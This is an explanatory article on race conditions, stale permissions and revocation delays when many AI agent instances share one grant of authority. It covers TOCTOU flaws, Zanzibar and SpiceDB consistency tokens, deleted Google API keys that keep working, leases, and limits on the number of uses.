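# Race conditions and stale permissions when many AI agents share one grant of authority

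## How one grant comes to be used by many agents, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files, sending messages, changing records or buying things, and ordinary software carries them out. To act in someone's name, the agent needs permission. People often give that permission once, as a login, an approval, a key or a budget, and then let many copies of the agent use it, or let one copy use it for hours. Computer scientists have known for decades that programs can go wrong when several of them rely on the same changeable facts at the same time. A check can be out of date by the time a program acts on it, two programs can spend the same money, and a permission can keep working after its owner withdraws it. AI agents have all three problems, with longer delays and more programs running at once.

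### How an agent acts on a grant

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, which are functions such as "look up a price" or "place an order". It writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context (the text the model works from), and the model decides on the next call. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can observe or change things outside itself only through tool calls. The paper also notes that the context only grows, so a value returned by a tool stays in the text, and the agent keeps treating it as true until it reads the value again or receives a message that it has changed.

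A call to a protected service carries a credential, the token or key that proves the agent's right to make it. The credential is backed by a grant, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines as a delegation of part of the user's authority under stated conditions. The paper defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. A credential is easy to confuse with the grant behind it, and the mistake is serious because software can copy a token ten times, but all ten copies still refer to one budget.

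Some calls only read, while others have an effect, meaning a lasting change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a deployed program. The commit point is the last moment when a system can still refuse the effect, and the enforcement point is the service that carries out the effect and can refuse it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how an agent often reads an approval, prepares its request and commits later. Problems arise from the interval between reading the approval and committing.

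Suppose an office manager lets a purchasing agent spend up to $500 with a supplier to equip a new colleague. The agent starts three workers, one to buy a monitor, one a chair and one a desk, and gives each the same credential. Each worker is an agent instance, a running copy with its own context. Four instances, including the original agent, now share one grant.

### How the sharing comes about

Agents can come to share a grant without anyone deciding that they should. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the built-in sub-agents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that starts them, according to the documentation page *Create custom subagents*. A sub-agent can also use the parent session's existing connection to an outside server. Sub-agents run in the background by default, and when one needs permission, the request appears in the main session. If the user grants permission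 for the rest of the session, it applies to everything in that session, including the main conversation and the other sub-agents. By default, the model can't start more sub-agents once 20 are running, and sub-agents can nest three layers deep. There is no cap on the total number started over a session.

Users can also run sessions side by side, schedule them in the cloud, or use one command to split a large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents, according to Anthropic's overview of parallel work. Each sub-agent gets its own copy of the files, which keeps their edits separate, but they can still draw on the same account or budget.

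Long delays can cause much the same problems as large numbers of agents. A job that an agent queues may run long after it was approved, and Lyu and colleagues note that a single agent may run for hours or even days. If an instance checks its permission at nine and acts on it at noon, someone could have changed that permission in the meantime.

### The race between check and use

A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which concurrent steps run. The most important kind here is the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program then acts on the outdated result. Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996) analyses the standard example, which comes from the UNIX operating system.

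Some UNIX programs run with the administrator's powers no matter who starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file, but only if the user who started it could have written to that file. The program first uses the operating system's `access` call to check whether the user may write to `/tmp/X`, then uses `open` to open `/tmp/X` for writing. Between the two calls, an attacker replaces `/tmp/X` with a link of the same name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file without having checked it, so the attacker can write to it. Several versions of `xterm`, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

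Bishop and Dilger split the flaw into two conditions. The programming condition is that there is an interval between two operations and the second depends on the first. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can change what the second operation relies on during that interval. The same code is safe if the file is in a directory that the attacker cannot alter. For the purchasing agent, the environmental condition is nearly always met in the normal course of business, because suppliers change prices, managers change their minds, and the other workers spend money.

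A file descriptor can fix the race in the file example. UNIX looks up a file's name each time a program uses it, but opening the file gives the program a descriptor that refers directly to that file. If the check and the write both go through the descriptor, no other program can swap the file in between. A more general fix is to make the check and the action atomic, so that they happen as one step that nothing else can interrupt or see half done. If a service compares a price with a balance and deducts it in one atomic step, a second buyer can't act between the comparison and the deduction. But an atomic step protects only the facts it covers, so if it covers the balance but not the approval, the approval can still change unnoticed.

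### Where the permission is recorded

A service can keep a permission list and look up the requester on it at each request. The owner withdraws a permission by deleting its entry. The alternative is a capability, which is a credential that itself carries the right. The service then only has to confirm that the credential is genuine and covers the request. Capabilities are quick to check and easy to pass to a helper, but they are harder to take back because there may be no entry to delete.

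A UNIX file descriptor behaves like a small capability and shows the trade-off. The operating system checks permission when a program opens the file. If the owner later removes the permission, the program can usually keep writing through the descriptor it already holds. Using the descriptor therefore protects the program from a swapped file but leaves a stale permission, one that the system still accepts after the file's owner has withdrawn it.

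Several recent designs for agents use credentials of this sort. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens whose limits a delegate can tighten but never loosen, so a worker cannot widen its own powers. But each token's limit applies separately, so three workers with $500 tokens can spend $1,500 in total unless somebody keeps a common count. As Zhou and Zhang argue, a valid credential cannot by itself show that an action is still authorized, because another agent may have used up the allowance or the owner may have revoked the grant.

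A permission list avoids this only if the service reads the current version, and large services keep copies of their data in many places. *Eventually Consistent* (2007), a post by Amazon's Werner Vogels on the blog All Things Distributed, defines the usual terms. Under strong consistency, every read after an update returns the new value. Under eventual consistency, readers may get the old value for a while, but if no further updates arrive, they all eventually get the new one. Vogels called this delay the inconsistency window. Operators accept it because waiting for every copy to agree before answering slows the service and can make it unavailable when the links between copies fail.

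When a permission is withdrawn, the inconsistency window is the time before the withdrawal takes effect everywhere. The major cloud providers' permission systems have this delay. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* puts the typical delay for a policy change at about two minutes, and Amazon Web Services' *Troubleshoot IAM* tells developers to design their applications to account for such delays.

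### Three ways to misspend $500

In the first example, the worker finds a chair for $200, spends forty seconds comparing reviews, and orders it. Meanwhile, the supplier has raised the price to $260. The credential is genuine and the sum is under the limit, so the order goes through at a price the worker never checked. This is the outdated check, a TOCTOU flaw that occurs here without an attacker. The supplier could prevent this by accepting the order only at the price the worker saw.

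Now suppose that prices don't change and each of the three items costs $200. The workers look up the budget within a second or two of one another, and each finds $500 remaining. Each places its order, subtracts $200 from the figure it read, and writes back $300. The company has now spent $600, though no worker has broken its instructions. Its record still shows $300 left, so a fourth order would pass as well. In general, if n workers each check an order against the same outdated reading of a limit L, they can spend up to n times L, which is $1,500 here.

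An atomic check-and-deduct stops this. The balance goes from $500 to $300 to $100, and the service refuses the third order. The agent could also give each worker a portion of the money beforehand that only that worker may spend, which is called escrow.

The last failure can happen with a single buyer and an unchanged price. The new colleague decides not to come, so the manager withdraws the grant at 10:00. The supplier's ordering system works from a copy of the permission list that refreshes at 10:02. At 10:01:30 the desk worker sends its order, and the system accepts it. Revocation lag is the time between when a permission is withdrawn and the last effect accepted under it, in this case 90 seconds. If no worker had placed an order in those two minutes, the lag would have been zero, but only by luck, because the system would still have accepted one.

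The atomic deduction doesn't prevent this. It would limit spending to $500, but some of that money could still go out after the manager had said stop, because the service would be checking an old copy. Revoking the worker's credential also doesn't recall an order that is already with the supplier. Zhou and Zhang observe that stopping a submitted request requires coordination with the service executing it.

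### Why agents make old races worse

In the UNIX example, the gap lies between two neighbouring lines of code, and an attacker has to act within it. An agent's gap includes the time its model takes to run. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, timed pairs of tool calls in a simulated office-chat environment and found an average of 1.70 seconds between the two calls. They used GPT-4o, which answers without a long phase of reasoning, so their figure is probably near the low end for agents. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the time for model reasoning at seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for the tool call itself. While one agent is reasoning, others can change the shared facts several times.

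Lyu and colleagues recorded such a race on a live cluster, a group of machines that run programs together. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version, and a second had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services for a later release. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. The second agent read the service's version number at 4.5 seconds, when it was still the faulty one, and created the copy from that version at 6.1 seconds. The first agent repaired the services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the cluster still had a faulty copy waiting to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the good version.

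It is a single trace from a test workload, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does weaken the case for the common advice to give each agent its own things to change, because these two agents already changed different things, and the fault was in what they had read. Yang and colleagues limit their warning to agents that share changeable state, and expect less danger where the inputs are separate. Separate inputs offer less protection under a shared grant, because workers buying from three unrelated shops still depend on the same limit and on a grant that could be withdrawn.

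A given delay does more damage when more agents are acting and when they act faster. A person who places one order every two minutes might get a single order through during a two-minute delay. Three workers that each send a request every five seconds would get 72 through. Concurrent agents can also overwrite each other's records without any sign of it. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating the state that agents share, had four agents write to the same entry under a rule that the last write wins, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. The rule made overwriting close to inevitable, so the result matters more for showing that the overwrites were silent. A budget record that works this way can be wrong without producing an error message.

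Retries are a newer difficulty. A conventional program that gets no reply can resend the identical request under the same label, and a receiver that keeps track of labels can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang note that after a timeout an agent may instead change the details, split the request or switch to another tool, so the second attempt no longer matches the first. If the monitor worker gets no reply from the supplier and orders a different model of monitor, the company may end up buying two monitors.

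Unlike conventional programs, models can judge whether a change matters. When Lyu and colleagues notified agents of concurrent changes, a cheap model misjudged the notice's relevance in only 5% of trials. But this ability helps only if something sends the notice and it arrives before the commit point.

These faults can occur without an attacker, or even a language model. In October 2025 a race in ordinary automation took down DynamoDB, an Amazon database service that many other services depend on, for nearly three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that three independent programs kept the service's network addresses up to date by applying a series of plans. Each program checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One program ran into unusual delays and kept retrying while a second applied a much newer plan and began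 deleting old ones. The delayed program, relying on its long-outdated check, then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that old plan along with every address in it. The automation could not recover, so engineers had to repair the damage by hand.

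## Google's Zanzibar: permission checks that respect the order of changes

In the $500 example, the supplier accepted an order after the manager had withdrawn the grant, because the supplier's system read an old copy of the permission list. Google runs the same risk whenever somebody stops sharing a file. Hundreds of its applications, including Drive, Calendar, Photos and YouTube, keep their permissions in a system called Zanzibar, which checks, for example, whether Bob may view a document.

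*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system held more than two trillion permission entries, with a full copy in each of more than 30 locations. In one week of December 2018 it handled up to 4.2 million checks a second. It had been available over 99.999% of the time for three years, which matters because a service that gets no answer has to turn the user away. It answered more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds, but it can only answer that fast by reading a nearby copy, which may be out of date.

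### How Zanzibar records permissions

Each entry is a relation tuple, which links an object, a relation and a user. For example, `doc:budget#viewer@bob` means that Bob may view the budget document. A group can take the place of the user, so `folder:quotes#viewer@group:purchasing#member` lets every member of the purchasing group view the quotes folder. An application can also set general rules, such as letting anyone who can view a folder view the documents in it. Removing someone from a group can therefore end their access to thousands of documents without changing any of those documents' entries.

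Permission lists can be overwritten in the same way as the budget record. A script that writes back an old version can restore an agent that an administrator has just removed. To prevent this, the script can read a "lock" entry along with the list and ask Zanzibar to accept its changes only if the lock entry hasn't changed since. If it has, Zanzibar rejects the write and the script must start again from the current list.

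### The new enemy problem

A person who has just lost access is a "new enemy" if the system shows them something that others added after the access was removed. Pang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

One failure occurs when the system applies permission changes in the wrong order. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. The move also changes permissions, because the documents inherit the folder's viewers. If a server has applied the move but not the removal, Bob can read the new documents.

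In the other case, the system applies an old permission list to new content. Alice removes Bob from a document, and Charlie then adds a paragraph to it. The server uses the list from before the removal to decide who may read the new paragraph. This can't be an error in the order of permission changes, because there is only one.

An agent can become a new enemy in a few seconds. Suppose the purchasing agent has access to a folder of supplier quotes:

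- **10:00:00.** The office manager removes the agent from the folder.
- **10:00:03.** A colleague opens a document in the folder and adds the highest price the company is willing to pay.
- **10:00:05.** One of the agent's instances opens the document. The request goes to a data centre whose copy of the permissions ends at 09:59:58. The check succeeds, and the agent reads the secret price.

Nobody allowed the agent to see that price, which wasn't in the document while the agent had access. The leak can happen without a breakdown, because a copy seven seconds behind is normal in a system like Zanzibar, whose storage sends replication heartbeats (regular signals that keep the copies in step) every eight seconds.

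### How a token stored with the content prevents the leak

Zanzibar stores its permissions in Spanner, Google's worldwide database, which gives every write a timestamp. If one change comes before another and could have led to it, the earlier change always has the lower timestamp. Pang and colleagues call this property external consistency, and it holds even if Alice told Charlie about the removal by telephone. Lamport clocks, an older method, also order events, but they require everyone involved to pass along clock values, which people don't do over the telephone.

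Zanzibar evaluates each check at a single timestamp, using every permission change up to that moment and none after it. This is enough to fix the wrong-order case. If the timestamp is before Charlie's move, the new documents don't yet inherit the folder's viewers. If it is later, the check includes both the move and the removal that came before it.

It is not enough for the secret price, because the document's text is stored outside Zanzibar. The application has to connect the two, which it does in these steps:

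1. When the colleague saves the new text, the document service sends Zanzibar a content-change check, which establishes whether the colleague may edit the document. Zanzibar always evaluates this check on the latest data.
2. If the answer is yes, Zanzibar returns a zookie with it. This is a token that encodes the time of the data used for the check.
3. The document service stores the text and the zookie together in one atomic write.
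4. When anyone opens the document, the service sends the stored zookie along with the permission check. Zanzibar must then use data at least as fresh as the zookie.

The check has to use data from the time of the edit or later. The removal came before the edit, so that data includes it. In the example, the zookie carries the time 10:00:03. At 10:00:05 the local copy is too old, so Zanzibar gets fresher data from another region, finds the removal, and refuses the request.

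Zanzibar could avoid the tokens by using the latest data for every check, but that would mean slow round trips between continents and more outages. A zookie sets only the earliest acceptable time for the data, so Zanzibar can choose any later time. It rounds these times to one or ten seconds so that many checks can share a cached result. Requests with a zookie more than ten seconds old outnumber the fresher ones by about a hundred to one, and Zanzibar can usually answer them from a local copy. These checks took about 9 milliseconds at the 95th percentile (the time within which 95% of checks finish), compared with 60 milliseconds for checks with a fresher zookie. Most users therefore see no added delay from the protection, which mainly slows checks on documents that somebody has just changed.

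All this depends on the application storing the zookie and sending it back. If a request has no zookie, Zanzibar uses a default staleness, which each server adjusts to keep answers fast. Faults in the software around the permission system can also make its checks ineffective. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a business AI platform whose gateway sometimes failed to tie a user's session to one workspace and silently fell back to the user's global permissions. Later checks could have allowed too much even if they used up-to-date permission data. The engineers fixed this by making the gateway refuse the request instead.

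In 2019, Google Cloud's permission system was a layer on top of Zanzibar, yet Google Cloud now tells customers that a policy change typically takes two minutes to take effect. These facts are years apart, but they suggest that a consistent store doesn't by itself make the services built on it apply changes as quickly.

### SpiceDB's consistency levels and their cost

Other organisations can run a similar system. SpiceDB is an open-source implementation of Zanzibar's design from the company AuthZed, and its version of the zookie is the ZedToken. Developers choose how fresh the data must be for each request, from four levels that AuthZed's *Consistency* sets out:

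| Level | Data used | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| `minimize_latency` (default for checks) | A recent snapshot, probably in the cache | Fastest, but the new enemy problem can occur |
| `at_least_as_fresh` | Data no older than the ZedToken sent | Can still use the cache, but the application must keep track of tokens |
| `at_exact_snapshot` | Data from the exact moment in the ZedToken | Fails once SpiceDB has discarded data that old |
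| `fully_consistent` | The latest data when the request begins | Bypasses the cache, which makes it slower and puts more load on the database |

At the default level, a change can take about five seconds to show. Two other settings can lengthen this window, according to AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency*. In one load test, AuthZed allowed up to ten seconds.

The same test gives a rough idea of how much time the cache saves. The 95th-percentile time for a check was 5.76 milliseconds with nearly 96% of lookups served from the cache, and 17.1 milliseconds in a run with no cache hits. The comparison is loose because the runs used different hardware and very different loads. But Auth0, which sells a competing service, found a similar gap, from 19.5 milliseconds without caching to 5 milliseconds with a cache ratio of 75%.

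A dozen extra milliseconds would hardly matter to an agent that spends seconds reasoning between tool calls. Overload is the more serious problem. AuthZed's *Zed File #Z-4902* describes a customer whose 95th-percentile latency reached one second, with spikes that coincided with `fully_consistent` traffic. The engineers found that the customer's application was sending up to 800 checks within milliseconds, more than its database could handle. Combining the checks into bulk requests solved the problem. A large group of agents that all check their permissions at the start of a job could produce a similar burst.

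Not every system inspired by Zanzibar has the token. OpenFGA, another open-source system, was still considering it in September 2026, according to its *Query Consistency Modes*. With OpenFGA's cache off, which is the default, every query gets strongly consistent data. Auth0 keeps results in two layers of cache for ten seconds each, so its service can honour a deleted permission for up to 20 seconds. Its stricter setting skips the caches, but a request that reaches a different region from the original change can still get old data.

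### Where the guarantee stops

The zookie protects only content that has changed since the agent's access was withdrawn. If the manager removes the agent at 10:00 and nobody edits the document afterwards, the document's zookie still carries the time of the last edit, perhaps weeks ago. A permission check can use any snapshot since then, including one from 09:59:58, when the agent still had access. The agent can keep reading until the general limit on staleness rules out snapshots from before the removal, which takes a few seconds in SpiceDB's default configuration.

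AuthZed's engineers accept this on purpose. Moshenko (2021), in *Enforcing Causal Ordering in Distributed Systems*, argues that showing people an exact copy of something they could already see does no harm, since they might have saved it. Moshenko also writes that the system never returns a false yes, which is true only if a yes to a removed user doesn't count as false when the content is unchanged.

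The argument also treats having access to a document as the same as having read it. An agent may have access to a shared drive of 4,000 files but have opened only three. If the manager withdraws access because the job is over, the remaining files are all new to the agent, and several instances working in parallel could open many of them in five seconds. A person with access to the drive could also open unread files, but far fewer in that time.

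Developers can narrow this gap by storing a new token when they remove access as well as when the content changes, as AuthZed recommends. This is easy for a single document, but when they remove access at the level of a folder or group, the application has to either look up the parent's token as well or replace the tokens on everything underneath.

Lists of documents get less protection. AuthZed's *Consistency is the Key to Performance and Safety* (2024) advises developers to use the fast default for them, on the grounds that a removed user would see at most a title. That risk is usually acceptable, but a title such as "Offer to acquire Northfield Ltd" reveals most of the secret.

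Stale permissions are hardest to justify when they authorize an action. If a user has lost the right to delete a document, a check that uses stale data can still let them delete it, so AuthZed advises using fresher data. Zanzibar's content-change check already uses the latest data for edits, but a payment or an outgoing message may not go through any such check. SpiceDB uses its fast default unless the developer requests a stricter check.

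Even the strictest level limits only how old the data may be when the system checks a permission, not how long the caller keeps the answer. An agent that received an up-to-date approval an hour ago can still act on it after the permission is withdrawn, unless the service that carries out the action checks again. The agent also keeps the text of any documents it has already read.

Zanzibar has a Watch interface that streams permission changes to applications in near real time. Pang and colleagues provide it for applications that keep their own indexes of permissions. A developer could also use the stream to tell running agents that a permission has been removed, but this would only help if the notice arrived before an agent used the permission.

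The guarantee also doesn't cover actions already under way. A `fully_consistent` request fixes its snapshot when it begins, so a withdrawal that arrives while SpiceDB is working out the answer doesn't affect that answer. A withdrawal that arrives after SpiceDB has answered affects only later checks.

Tallam makes the more general point that Zanzibar and its descendants don't natively handle permissions that change during an agent's task. The developer has to decide when to check. A single check at the start is simple, but it misses every later withdrawal. Checking at each access catches them, though the task may then fail halfway and leave work to undo. A check before the agent hands over its results can keep those results from someone who has lost the right to see them, but it comes too late for an order the agent placed during the task, which needs a check at the commit point.

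## Deleted cloud keys that still work, and ways to shorten the delay

A permission check in Zanzibar or SpiceDB may rely on data that is a few seconds old, but some credentials that agents use keep working much longer than that after someone revokes them. One is the Google API key, a string that a program sends with each request to a service such as Maps or Gemini, Google's AI model. The key doesn't identify a person or a machine, so it works for anyone who has a copy, including every instance of an agent and anyone who steals it. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reports tests by the security company Aikido in which a key kept working for almost 23 minutes after deletion.

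### How long the keys kept working

Aikido ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. In each trial, the testers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The shortest time between deletion and the last accepted request was nearly 8 minutes, the median was about 16, and the longest was nearly 23. The testers repeated the check a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault.

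Some of Google's servers refused the key within seconds while others kept accepting it, so whether a request succeeded depended on which server received it. One minute after the deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The success rate didn't fall steadily. According to Leon, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*, over 90% of requests succeeded in some minutes and fewer than 1% in others.

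The true delays may be longer than the measured ones because Aikido kept its request rate low to avoid burdening Google's systems. At four requests a second and a success rate of 1%, only two or three requests succeed in a minute, so the test could easily miss the last few servers that still accept a key.

A second experiment used machines in three Google Cloud regions, all sending requests with the same deleted key. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests succeeded from the eastern United States, 60% from western Europe and 32% from South-East Asia. Over the full window, the median success rate was about 49% in both the US and European regions and 22% in the Asian one. Leon couldn't explain the difference from outside Google, since a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily send its requests to servers in Singapore. The difference means that agent instances sharing a key can lose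 access at different times.

The delay depends on the type of credential. Keys for Maps and for BigQuery, a Google database service, behaved like the Gemini keys. But Google's service account keys, which belong to accounts set up for programs, stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion. A newer format of Gemini key took about a minute. Leon doesn't say how many trials produced these two figures. The security researcher Eduard Agavriloae had earlier found that deleted AWS access keys stopped working after about 4 seconds.

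### Google's response

Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google to be saying that the delay was a known property of the system and not a security issue. Large providers accept such delays to keep their systems fast and available. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* puts the delay at "several seconds or longer" in a permission system that handled a couple of thousand requests a second in 2011 and over half a billion by 2023.

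This explains why there is a delay, but it's a weak defence of a 16-minute delay when Google's own service account keys stop working in 5 seconds. Google also told users, in the dialog for deleting a key, that the key could no longer be used once deleted. In the undated Google Cloud guide *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin compares a compromised key to a lost credit card and advises deleting the key first. Yankulin mentions that users can restore the key within 30 days, but not that it may keep working after deletion.

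Google reopened the report on 22 May 2026, a day after Johnson's article appeared, and gave it the top priority level, P0. By early December 2026, neither Google nor Aikido appeared to have announced a fix.

Until there is one, Leon advises owners to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation and to watch the key's usage during that time. Google's console shows accepted requests for each key, but it groups refused requests from all deleted keys under a single label. The owner therefore can't tell whether a refused request came from the leaked key or from a forgotten program using another deleted key.

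Other ways of removing access can be slower still. Google Cloud says that a policy change may take seven minutes or longer, and that removing someone from a group may take hours. Group removals generally take longer to spread than additions. If an agent gets its access through a group, changing the policy is therefore usually quicker than removing the agent from the group.

A permission can keep working after the record shows that it has been removed. At AWS, an administrator who removes a permission and reads the record back sees the change immediately, because the system for managing permissions always returns the latest version. The servers that decide whether to allow a request use a separate system, which updates later. Only a test request can show that the change has reached the server that answers it, and the Google trials show that another server may answer differently.

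### From minutes to calls

The table shows how many calls a group of agents could send before each delay ends, assuming 100 calls a second for easy comparison.

| Deleted credential | Delay | Calls sent at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds | 400 |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 500 |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | 6,000 |
| Google API key, shortest trial | Nearly 8 minutes | 48,000 |
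| Google API key, median | About 16 minutes | 96,000 |
| Google API key, longest trial | Nearly 23 minutes | 138,000 |

For the Google API keys, these totals are too high because many requests fail during the window. Google would accept about 47,000 of the 96,000 calls in a median window at a 49% success rate, and about 21,000 at a 22% rate. These estimates are rough because the success rates come from the regional experiment and the delays come from the original ten trials.

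The correction matters less for any one call, because a program can try again. If each attempt independently has a 22% chance of success, ten attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. An agent can do this without bad intentions, because ordinary software often retries failed requests automatically.

A single agent that reasons between calls won't reach 100 calls a second. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.70 seconds between calls, so reaching that rate would take 170 instances, although a script written by one agent could reach it alone. The three purchasing workers from the $500 example, each sending a request every five seconds, would send 576 requests in a median window. About 280 would succeed, which is already far too many for purchases.

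A spending limit can contain the damage if it stays fixed. Johnson reports that Google automatically raised the spending cap of some established customers from $250 to $100,000 when their usage spiked. Google refunded a total of $154,000 in three cases of stolen keys that The Register raised with the company.

### Giving out a link instead of the permission

Computer scientists faced the problem of withdrawing copied credentials long before cloud services existed. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems*, examined the conflict between sharing access freely and revoking it later. Suppose Alice gives Bob a capability for a file and Bob copies it for others. If Alice later gives Bob a weaker capability, Bob still has the old one. Alice could search memory for every copy, but if Bob's program is running, it can move the copies during the search.

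One quick remedy is to change the file's internal identifier, but this makes every existing capability for the file useless, so everyone loses access. Disabling a cloud service account has a similar drawback. When the hosting company Railway disclosed a security incident in October 2026, EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* reported that disabling a service account could stop access immediately but would interrupt every program using it. An owner may hesitate to disable an account that one misbehaving agent shares with forty useful ones.

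Redell's preferred remedy is indirection. Alice keeps the real capability in a small link object and gives Bob a capability that only points to the link. When Bob uses it, the operating system follows the link to the real capability and carries out the operation without giving Bob the real capability. Bob can make any number of copies, but they all go through the link, so Alice can disable them all by destroying the link. She can also reduce what the link allows.

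Bob can do the same for Carol by creating a second link that leads to the first. The operating system then follows both links and allows only what both permit. Alice can cut off Bob and Carol together, while Bob can cut off only Carol. With the same arrangement, the purchasing agent could stop the desk worker without affecting the others, and the manager could stop them all.

Inside one computer, the system can read the current link every time. Cloud services have to look it up over a network, and if they keep local copies of the link to save time, the old permission can keep working from those copies. Indirection gives the owner one place to withdraw the permission, but how quickly the withdrawal takes effect depends on how often services check that place.

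### Letting permission run out

A lease limits how long a copy can be trusted. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. The server sends a file with a lease of, say, ten seconds, and won't change the file during that time without the holder's approval. When somebody wants to change it, the server requests approval from all current leaseholders, which discard their copies and approve. If one doesn't respond, the server waits until that lease ends before making the change.

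The same rule covers information about who may open the file, so it also works for withdrawing a permission. Suppose the supplier's ordering system holds a lease on the purchasing grant until 10:00:10, and the manager withdraws the grant at 10:00:00. If the ordering system acknowledges the change, the withdrawal takes effect at once. If it is unreachable, the manager sees "pending" until 10:00:10. Either way, the ordering system has stopped using the old permission by the time the manager sees "withdrawn". Google's dialog, in contrast, confirmed the deletion while servers were still accepting the key.

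Leases depend on reasonably accurate clocks, because a holder whose clock runs slow may use its copy for too long. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the time the holder may rely on its copy, to allow for clock differences and message delays.

They also calculated how many messages leases save. In their file system, a client read files 0.864 times a second on average, so a ten-second lease covered the read that obtained it and 8.6 more. This cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date to about a tenth of the number needed when the client checked at every read, and longer leases saved few more.

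Many access tokens use only the time limit. The issuer records a withdrawal immediately, without waiting for holders to agree, and services keep accepting the token until it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, suggest a lifetime of about five minutes. The agent must then request a new token, and the request fails if the grant has been withdrawn. At 100 calls a second, an agent could make up to 30,000 calls after the withdrawal, or 15,000 on average if the withdrawal comes at a random moment in the token's life.

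Expiry has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a message reaching the service, which reads the end time from the token and compares it with its own clock. An owner who enforces a time limit by deleting the key does depend on such a message. Leon points out that a company that creates a Google API key for a short job and deletes it afterwards has to allow another 23 minutes before it can count on the key no longer working.

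Expiry also protects owners who never notice a problem. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public code repositories for keys left in their files. In July 2026, 543,699 of the keys it found still worked, and half of those had been exposed for more than 784 days. The oldest dated from 2009. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI API Key Expiration* (2026), OpenAI added expiry dates for its API keys in September 2026 and let organisations set a maximum lifetime for their keys. A maximum of a few months would have ended most of the exposures Truffle Security found, but it wouldn't help an owner who needs to stop an agent within a minute.

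### Asking the issuer, or waiting for a notice

A service can avoid relying on an old token by asking the issuer at each use whether the token is still valid, a check called token introspection. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the added delay acceptable in most cases, though they give no measurements. An extra tenth of a second would hardly matter for an agent that thinks for several seconds before each purchase. It would matter much more for a program making 100 calls a second, and the issuer would have to answer a query for each call.

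The service may have to check more than one token. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget for a trip, and that agent gives a flight agent a token for $1,500. The traveller can stop everything by revoking the coordinator's token, but only if the airline's booking service checks the flight agent's token, then the coordinator's token it came from, and so on up the chain. This resembles Redell's chain of links, but each step may now require a network request, so longer chains take longer to check.

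Introspection also fails in ways that a token with a built-in expiry doesn't. If the service can't reach the issuer, it must either refuse valid requests or accept some that it can't check. If the issuer responds from an old copy of its records, introspection doesn't remove the delay. Even a correct response can go out of date before the commit point.

Alternatively, the issuer can send a notice when a permission ends. OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, lets a program send the issuer a request to revoke a token, but this doesn't notify the services that accept the token. With the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, an issuer can send subscribed services a standard message that a login session has ended. Some services receive these messages as they are sent, while others collect them at intervals, which adds to the delay.

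Notices are fast and use few resources when nothing changes, but if one is lost, the old permission stays in force. An expiry time on every token limits how long it can last. The notice also has to reach the enforcement point, because an agent that receives it may be faulty or may already have sent its next request.

Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard under which every leaked key would be revoked or being revoked within 60 seconds of its discovery. That would be much faster than a 16-minute delay, but at 100 calls a second it would still leave time for 6,000 calls.

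### Limiting the number of uses

All these methods limit how long an agent can act after its permission is withdrawn, so a faster agent can do more in that time. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) argues for limiting the number of actions instead. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, compares revocation to cache coherence, a standard problem in computer hardware. Each processor keeps copies of data from shared memory, and when one processor changes a value, the others must stop using their old copies. Similarly, a token is a copy of a permission, and revoking the permission leaves the copy out of date.

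Hardware designers label each copy with a state, such as "shared" or "invalid", and set rules for moving between states. Parakhin applies these states and rules to credentials, including the in-between states in which the issuer has revoked a permission but the holder hasn't yet acknowledged the revocation. The harmful calls happen in that interval, and an analysis that treats revocation as instantaneous would miss them.

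The model gives an upper bound on unauthorized calls for each of four methods. *v* is the number of calls the agent makes per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The results are for a scenario where one agent makes 100 calls per tick and loses its permission at the start.

| Method | Upper bound on calls | Calculation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token expires | *v* × lifetime | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
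| The agent checks at intervals | *v* × (network delay + interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| The issuer sends a notice | *v* × network delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| The token allows *n* uses | *n* | 50 | 50 |

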